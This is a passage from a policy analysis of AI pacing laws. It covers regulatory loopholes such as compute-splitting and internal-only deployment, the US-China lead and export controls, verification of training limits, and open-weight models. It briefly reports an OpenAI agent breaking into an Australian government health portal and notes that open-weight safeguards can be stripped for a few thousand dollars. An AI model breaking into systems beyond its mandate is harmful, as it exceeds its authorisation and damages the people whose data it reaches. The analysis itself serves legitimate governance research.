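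A developer has a better chance of escaping by splitting the computation with another company. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and an unrelated company adds another 0.8 × 10^26. The finished model is well above the threshold of 10^26, because SB 53 counts later training too. But the law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power that person has used or intends to use, so each company could argue that it falls short. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) handles this better because it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably cover companies that planned the split together.

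New York's law has a different gap. Its first version covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, but the final version dropped them. If a law with this gap applied only once a model was sold, a developer could avoid it by selling only the small imitation and keeping the large original for its own researchers.

### The model that nobody buys

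Internal use is the most serious of these gaps, because a developer can gain a great deal from a model it never sells. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives two early examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of the models it ran on.

An American developer could train a model in Abu Dhabi and let only its own researchers there use it, to find better training methods. A law that applies only when a model is sold would not cover this, however dangerous the model was. The developer could then email the new methods back to the United States.

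Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, finds several ways the AI Act might still apply. The developer could be putting a system into service for its own use in the EU, or its European staff could count as "deployers" of the system. If the system runs elsewhere but researchers in Paris use its results, the Act's rule on output used in the EU might apply.

The main counterargument is that the Act exempts AI made and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which is more lenient toward laboratory work done under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year than toward product development. By analogy, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, but one that helps build the next commercial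 model would not.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers some support by explaining that the exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. But the Act's exclusion of pre-market research models remains an obstacle, and Pistillo calls the question open. Even if he is right, all of his routes need some connection to the EU. The developer could break that connection by denying its European staff access to the system and its results, which would be much less burdensome than obeying a limit on pace.

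American state laws are clearer about internal use but require less. California requires developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois requires similar reports, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York does too, but only for models with some presence in the state. A company that sells one model in New York could use a stronger one only in its Texas and California offices without reporting it to New York.

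A law could close the gap by applying to the developer instead of the model. A company that wanted to sell anything in the country would have to follow the rules for all its frontier models, wherever it trained or used them. Inspectors would need permission to visit foreign sites, but a country can use access to its market to help get that permission. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove foreign companies from American stock exchanges if American inspectors could not examine their auditors' work. China, which had resisted these inspections for over a decade, allowed them in 2022.

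This rule would still miss a developer that sold nothing in the country and raised its money elsewhere. Congress could reach some such developers by restricting what American citizens may do for them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence, and within days American suppliers began to withdraw their staff. Congress still could not reach a wholly foreign developer in a state unwilling to cooperate.

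### What holds a large developer in place

A frontier developer needs data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts or more, and it can't take that power supply with it when it moves. Jensen Huang of Nvidia estimated in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle for six months during a move wastes about $3.5 billion. That is more than the $3 billion that a three-month lead was worth in the earlier example of a developer weighing an EU fine. Moving to avoid a short delay would therefore make little sense, although moving to avoid a limit that lasted for years might.

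But existing data centres won't keep a fast-growing developer in a country for long if it can build new ones abroad. If its computing power doubles every year and all the new capacity goes overseas, three quarters of the total will be abroad after two years.

The Gulf states have offered to host this growth. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The site's capacity would be close to the 1.2 gigawatts planned for OpenAI's complex in Abilene, Texas, so Gulf data centres could in principle support frontier training.

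Data centers in the Gulf would not put OpenAI beyond Washington's reach, because the developer, one of the operators and the chip designer are all American. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with security and reporting conditions. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips draw around 70 megawatts. The US government can decide how fast such sites grow as long as exporting the best chips requires its permission.

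A developer can reincorporate in another state more easily than it can move its staff. California voids almost all contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers who don't want to leave San Francisco can work for a rival there. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General, OpenAI attributes much of its growth to being in California, with its talent and ideas. This tie will weaken if AI takes over more of the research, because a developer will then have fewer researchers to persuade to move.

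Investors and customers also make it harder to leave. A foreign company can sell shares in New York, but it then has to accept American disclosure rules. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for each new site can't easily do without American investors or customers.

### Do companies leave or comply?

The record is mixed on whether strict rules drive companies away, though trade groups often warn that they will. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, for instance, predicts that capital and talent will migrate if the United States copies European digital regulation.

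| Company and place | What it threatened or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google in China, 2010 | Refused to keep censoring its search results | Closed its mainland search engine |
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | Blocked Italian users after a privacy order | Returned within about four weeks with new privacy controls |
| OpenAI in the EU, 2023 | Sam Altman said it might leave if it couldn't comply with the AI Act | He said two days later that it had no plans to leave |
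| Apple in the EU, 2024 | Delayed its new AI features | Launched them the following spring |
| Meta in the EU, 2024 | Withheld its Llama models that process images | Still barred EU companies from using the 2025 version |
| X and SpaceX in California, 2024 | Elon Musk said he would move their headquarters | Moved both to Texas |

None of these disputes was about a limit on pace. Apple blamed EU competition law, Meta complained mainly about privacy rules, and Musk cited a Californian law on gender identity in schools. SpaceX still kept its large factory near Los Angeles. The cases suggest that companies readily withhold a product or move a head office, but seldom give up a large market for good.

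OpenAI's dispute with California fits this pattern. In September 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that the company might leave if the state obstructed its plan to become a for-profit company, with $19 billion of funding at stake. OpenAI denied any plan to leave. Bisnow's *Report says OpenAI could leave California but company denies it* noted that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices. In October, OpenAI signed the memorandum, committing to keep its headquarters in California and to give 21 days' notice before a move. But the directors' legal duties override that promise, and it doesn't cover where OpenAI trains its models.

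In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe such disputes as a game. A government regulates, and companies comply or evade. The government then extends its enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company that finds the rules too costly may leave. The paper argues that governments have to trade off this kind of arbitrage against fragmentation, in which every country has its own rules and companies lose the savings of selling one product everywhere.

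Companies sometimes avoid fragmentation by applying the strictest large market's rules everywhere, as Apple did when the EU required USB-C chargers. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues think it is unlikely for AI, at least in the short to medium term, because governments see AI as a matter of national power. Few other legislatures have copied the AI Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks.

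A limit on pace would test the Brussels effect more severely than a charger rule does. A company can remove a feature from its European product, but it can't train the same model slowly for Europe and quickly for everyone else, so it has to obey the limit everywhere or leave the EU. Suppose a developer earns 20 percent of its profit in the EU and 50 percent in the United States, and the limit would cost it 30 percent of its total profit. It would leave the EU to escape a European limit but obey an American one. If both imposed the same limit, it would lose 70 percent by refusing, and obeying would probably cost it less than 30 percent because more of its rivals would have to obey too.

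The United States is also where a developer would currently go to escape strict rules. Lancieri and colleagues regard President Trump's January 2025 order rescinding several of his predecessor's safety measures as an invitation to move there. A binding American law would remove the most attractive destination, and no other country combines comparable chips, capital and customers with looser rules for American companies.

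A threat to leave can succeed even if the developer never moves. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, though he gave other reasons. SB 53, the milder law that followed, has not driven OpenAI, Anthropic or Google out of California. This is weak evidence that developers would stay under a pacing law, because SB 53 requires so little that they had little reason to leave.

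## What if a rival state stays outside the law?

An American pacing law wouldn't apply to a Chinese developer, so the developer wouldn't have to relocate to escape it. The United States can force its own companies to slow down together, but no government can force the United States and China to do the same. Critics conclude that a binding law would only shift the race from companies to states and then slow down one side.

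Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said in July 2025 that "the United States must win the AI race". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he calls superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Some companies that now endorse pacing used to make similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined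 to overtake us by 2030".

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still make this objection. If American developers wait and a Chinese company builds the same dangerous system a few months later, with fewer precautions, the disaster still happens. If the system works, China gets the military and economic advantage. Either way, the United States has given up its lead for nothing.

### How long does a lead last?

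If American developers are m months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their rivals' speed, the rivals close 1 − s months of the gap every month, so the lead lasts m / (1 − s) months. At half speed, for example, an 8-month lead lasts 16 months.

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The table shows how many months the lead would last.

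| Lead at the start | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 14 months | 14 | 28 | 56 |

A seven-month American lead allows seven months of delay before China draws level, whether the law slows developers sharply for a short time or slightly for longer. At half speed, American developers make seven months' progress in 14 months, which leaves them seven months behind where they would have been. At three-quarter speed, they make 21 months' progress in 28 months and fall behind by the same amount. If the United States wants to keep a three-month lead, the law can delay its developers by only four months.

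Aschenbrenner himself wanted the United States to have a healthy lead partly so that it could use some of it for safety. But seven months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and Larsen and Dean doubted that even a year would make advanced AI safe. The lead can also be used only once, so a strict law today might exhaust it before AI automates research, when many supporters of pacing think a delay would be most valuable.

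The estimate of the gap could be too low, since Epoch compares published models and American companies keep some of their best ones for internal use. The speeds may be wrong too. If METR is right that Anthropic recently sped up by a factor of 1.9, and Chinese developers are still moving at the old pace, Anthropic could halve its speed and still advance 95 percent as fast as they do, so its lead would hardly shrink. But Chinese developers also use AI in their research, so Anthropic's real speed advantage is probably smaller.

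### Does the follower depend on the leader?

China's speed depends partly on America's, because followers read the leader's papers, test its products and imitate its models. The formula leaves this out. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models through distillation. The US Treasury has since sanctioned a Chinese AI start-up over an alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation had no factual basis, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*.

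A developer that could only copy American advances would never overtake the American developers. If it reproduced each advance seven months later, it would narrow the gap during the first seven months of a slowdown, because it would still be reproducing the faster progress made before it. After that, its own progress would slow too.

Real followers copy the leader and also make progress on their own. Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying what American developers did seven months earlier, and the Americans drop to half speed. For the first seven months, China continues at full speed and closes half of the gap. Then the copied half of its progress slows to half speed, its overall speed falls to three quarters, and it needs another 14 months to close the rest. The American lead lasts 21 months, instead of the 14 it would last if China copied nothing, and allows about ten and a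 half months of delay instead of seven.

Nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American work. That share may also fall during a long slowdown, since they would have fewer new American methods to imitate and more reason to look for their own. An American law could reduce copying directly by requiring strong protection for model weights and checks on suspicious customers. These requirements would help the United States keep its lead even if the law never limited how fast developers could advance.

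### Can export controls lengthen the lead?

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills that would make it harder for China to buy or produce advanced chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to attach the bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one had not yet become law.

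- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, as a Commerce Department rule of 16 November already began to do.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the buyer's stock of them.
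- **The MATCH Act** covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply controls to foreign manufacturers such as the Dutch company ASML. A late change lets these companies keep servicing restricted machines in China if Washington gives permission.

The White House helped draft parts of the AI Overwatch Act but had still not endorsed the bills as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

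If such controls cut Chinese developers to 80 percent of their former speed while American developers moved at half speed, a seven-month lead would last about 23 months and allow almost 12 months of delay. The 80 percent figure is only illustrative. Controls on new chips take effect slowly because the old ones keep working, and controls on chipmaking machines take even longer. Both may matter most once AI does much of the research, when a large shortage of computing power would still make a company several times slower.

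A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that export controls will strengthen China. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He thinks the same is happening with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison has some force, but shipment figures don't measure quality. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it wanted to build its own, and that its chip industry was "probably many years behind". If China turns down chips it is allowed to buy, looser controls might not stop it from replacing them.

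Allies may also refuse to cooperate. The Dutch foreign minister said that the Netherlands makes its own decisions on export controls and that Congress should not pass the bill on chipmaking machines, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Beijing regards the controls as hostile. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that it denounced the three bills in July. Its commerce ministry complained again on 1 December about the rule on remote access. Washington can use controls to gain time for an American slowdown, but they may make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. It could also offer to relax some of them in return for restraint that inspectors can check.

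### Does winning bring security?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, rejects the idea that a country becomes safer by racing. He calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a government drops safety rules to win and plans to deal with the dangers afterwards. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow innovation, and the winner ends up more secure.

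On the first point, he cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from users' votes for the better of two chatbot answers, so it doesn't show how far apart the models are in dangerous skills. It also supports both sides, because a lead that disappears within months is a bad reason to give up safety rules, but a country with such a lead can't slow down for long without losing it.

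Abiri's evidence that rules don't hinder innovation includes a pilot of an American risk-management framework, in which 67 percent of participants said the framework streamlined their work. This is fair evidence for well-designed safety floors, but it doesn't support a limit on pace, because such a limit is meant to slow development.

Abiri's third argument is the best one. Faster development without safeguards would give hostile states and criminals better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and might leave everyone with systems that nobody controls. Such harm already crosses borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data. But a runaway Chinese system could harm Americans just as easily. The argument shows why both countries would gain by slowing down together, but it is much less help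 to a country deciding whether to slow down alone.

That decision depends partly on which game the two governments are playing. A government can lose its population in a disaster, so it should prefer mutual restraint at a lower level of danger than a company does. Fear of defeat increases the trust each side needs before it will risk restraint, but it doesn't make mutual restraint unstable. Public statements don't settle whether Trump and Xi see it this way. Trump said after their November meeting that both wanted regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That is hard to reconcile with his attacks on global rules.

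States can also put pressure on one another without a world government. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country would sabotage a rival's AI project, by hacking or even bombing its data centres, rather than let the rival achieve dominance. They expect the fear of sabotage to hold both sides back. The threat might work against a few huge data centres, but an attack based on a mistaken estimate of the rival's progress could start a war.

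### What does China want?

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

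Beijing has since taken loss of control more seriously, at least in official documents. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published a nonbinding safety framework that lists it among the risks to guard against. China's binding rules control the launch of public chatbots but don't limit how fast companies do research internally.

China's foreign ministry took a milder tone that month than Global Times, which had attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China. A ministry spokesman said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

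China has good reason to be suspicious of some limits. Like a company trailing the leader, it would stay behind if the limit allowed equal yearly growth, but would catch up under a common ceiling, which Washington wants to prevent. Any agreement on pace has to settle this conflict, even if both governments fear a disaster equally.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments returned to the subject in the spring because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements,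 which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither country made any commitment on the pace of development. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of US-China cooperation on AI as avoiding misunderstandings, exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and keeping humans in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

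Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks contained this promise, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

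The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in charge, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had set out an agenda in which the two sides would first define what counts as a serious risk and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a government that fails to report one. Finally, they would bring in other countries.

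Even this modest plan depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The public learned of the Gemini break-in about four months after it happened, and a government that learned of a break-in that late couldn't warn another government in time.

The same holds for stricter agreements, because a government can't credibly promise that its companies will train more slowly if it has no power to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this by requiring each member to pass laws that bind the people and companies on its territory. Congress did so in 1998, and international inspectors can now visit private American chemical plants. An American pacing law could serve the same purpose, and legislators could include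 a right to relax it if China refused to join. The law would give China no guarantee, but an American promise would have little credibility without it.

Abiri makes a similar point about China and the United States in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

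### What would an agreement have to verify?

| Promise | What the other side needs to know | How it could find out | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Whether anyone hid one | Victims, whistleblowers, its own investigators | Incidents that stay inside a company |
| Test models before release | Whether the tests were honest | Test the released model itself | Models for internal use |
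| Keep humans in military decisions | How weapons will work in a war | Exercises and spying | Software that changes later |
| Limit training | Where the chips are and what they compute | Chip registers, inspections, repeated calculations | Chips that nobody registered |

Unverified promises have a poor record when the stakes are high. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

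To verify a limit on training, each side would start by counting the other's chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record them at the factory and follow them to data centres. The tracking in the Chip Security Act would help, although its purpose is to stop smuggling. Eastland reports that Nvidia has also announced it will require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its processors for government audits. But neither measure would count the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

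Next they would have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask which run each one came from. To check the answer, they would repeat a short stretch of that run and see whether it produced the same weights.

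Random checks can work with a small sample. If a developer used one registered chip in 200 for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 600 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them, whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But these checks can't catch chips outside the register. If one percent of Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were missing from the records, inspectors would miss 5,720 chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. A frontier model now takes far more, and satellites could probably spot a secret data centre large enough to train one by its power supply and cooling.

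Secrecy is a harder problem than counting. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that China cannot give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. It expects serious cooperation only after a crisis. American companies would object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors. To protect secrets, inspectors could repeat the calculations in a sealed data centre that both governments had examined, and take away only the result of the comparison. Engineers have not yet shown that such a facility would work for frontier models and protect their secrets from a determined spy agency.

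Verification can miss some cheating and still be useful, but it has to be quick. If two countries are level and both moving at half speed, one that secretly returns to full speed gains half a month for every month it goes unnoticed. After six months it is three months ahead, which the other side might tolerate, but after two years it is a year ahead, which is more than the United States has usually led China by since 2023.

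## Can the law reach open-weight publishers and decentralized trainers?

Most pacing rules are written for a company that runs its models on servers it controls and that officials can order to stop. An open-weight publisher gives its model away, and a decentralized network may have nobody in charge to receive the order. Critics of pacing expect such developers to continue while the law restricts everyone else.

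What a state can do about open-weight publishers and decentralized trainers depends on who they are and when it acts. The table compares a domestic company and a foreign company that publish their weights, and a group that trains one model on many machines with no single owner.

| Where the law could act | Domestic publisher | Foreign publisher | Group with no single owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The same duties as any frontier developer | Limits on its access to chips and rented computing power | Registers of chips and large clusters |
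| Before publication | Compulsory tests | Tests only if its own government requires them | Duties for whoever organizes the run |
| Hosting site | Order to delete the files | Order to domestic sites, while foreign ones keep copies | The same, if the group uses a hosting site at all |
| Cloud provider | Order to stop running the model | The same order, for domestic providers | Refusal to rent chips to the run |
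| User | Bans for public bodies and large companies | The same | The same |

### Why nobody can take back a published model

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic in a letter that export controls now applied to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that Anthropic had to shut out every foreign national, including its own employees, and that by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The order was clumsy, but it worked within hours because users could reach the models only through services that Anthropic could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but the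 existing copies would have kept running.

A publisher also gives up its other means of control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Anyone with an open model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (2026) puts the cost of removing a leading Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

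If a government orders users to delete a model after its release, a bank will probably comply, but a criminal won't. Even willing companies may struggle to find the model, because a supplier can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. The committee compares this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace, but that equipment was easier to find because inspectors could see the radios on their masts.

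A regulator has one good chance to act on an open-weight model, before it is published. The regulator's testers have to judge the model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it. They also need a wider margin for error than with a closed model, because they can't reverse the release if they discover a new danger a month later.

### How far behind are the open models?

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. The leaders at the end of 2026 include Moonshot AI with Kimi K3, Zhipu (Z.ai) with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google publish weights too, but keep their best models closed. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

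| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability of the best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking skill | 6 to 7 months |

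AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, casts some doubt on that, although the two institutions use different tests. All these figures may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two. British and American testers found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, the House committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American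 developers compete with Zhipu, so that finding needs independent confirmation.

A lag of a few months is useful. AISI describes it as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. A law that slowed only the leading closed developers would shorten this time.

Suppose the leading closed developer would reach a dangerous capability in month 12, and an open-weight publisher four months behind would reach it in month 16. A law then halves the leader's speed but doesn't bind the publisher. When the publisher reaches the capability now depends on how much of its progress comes from copying what the leader did four months earlier.

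| | Leader reaches the capability | Publisher reaches it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months |
| Law, publisher copies nothing | Month 24 | Month 16 | None |
| Law, half the publisher's progress is copied | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |

If the publisher copies nothing, the law doesn't delay the capability's public release. The publisher catches up with the leader in month 8 and sets the pace from then on. Regulators must then either let the leader use what anyone can download or hold the leader back for very little gain in safety. If half of the publisher's progress is copied, it catches up in month 12, has nothing left to copy and continues at half speed. The law then delays public release by eight months, or by less if the publisher turns to its own research. Defenders lose their head start in both cases.

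### What present law requires of open models

The EU's AI Act exempts publishers of open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the publisher has the same duties as a closed developer. The Commission can request that a model be withdrawn, but withdrawing an open model would mainly stop new downloads from the publisher.

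The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations, and many open models stay below this threshold. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 4.9 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high on Epoch's capability index as GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and took an estimated eleven times as much computation. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but the comparison shows why a threshold that covers the leading models can miss others that are nearly as capable. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

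There is also a gap for people who modify a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and removing safeguards uses a tiny fraction of that.

California's SB 53 makes no exception for open models. It counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which fits publishing weights fairly well. But the law only covers models above a threshold of 10^26 training operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists Llama 3.1-405B as the open model trained with the most computation, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, though the newer Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may have used more. New York's law is similar. Neither state can stop a release, and the 90-day suspension in the proposed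 FRONTIER Act would be almost useless against an open model unless the Secretary of Commerce acted before publication.

The federal government does even less. In August the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models, and Senator Mark Warner has called for mandatory tests of cutting-edge models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei denies he ever advocated a ban on open weights.

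### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

An American law that required permission to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued over rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because the rules let officials block speech before publication. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites the encryption dispute and argues that officials should regulate "conduct, not code".

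The free-speech argument is weaker for model weights than for source code. A programmer can read source code to learn how its author solved a problem, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Courts also allow some restrictions on what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Similar reasoning could support a law against publishing models above a measured level of hacking ability, but not a law aimed at the political opinions in a model's output.

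The nearest precedent for blocking a dangerous publication that can't be undone is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A court might likewise let the government temporarily block the release of dangerous weights, but it would have less reason to if a foreign company had already published a comparable model.

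### What can a government do about a foreign publisher?

The US government can't make Zhipu submit its models for tests. Zhipu still publishes some of the best open models despite being on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Export controls can slow such a company before it releases a model, by limiting its access to computing power. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and fell behind schedule. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who said the new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the release until 2027. The limits took effect only on 19 November, so they probably don't explain the whole delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to foreign data centres.

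The effect varies by company. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said measures against copying would have a quicker but smaller effect, because they mainly disrupt the later training that companies do between flagship models.

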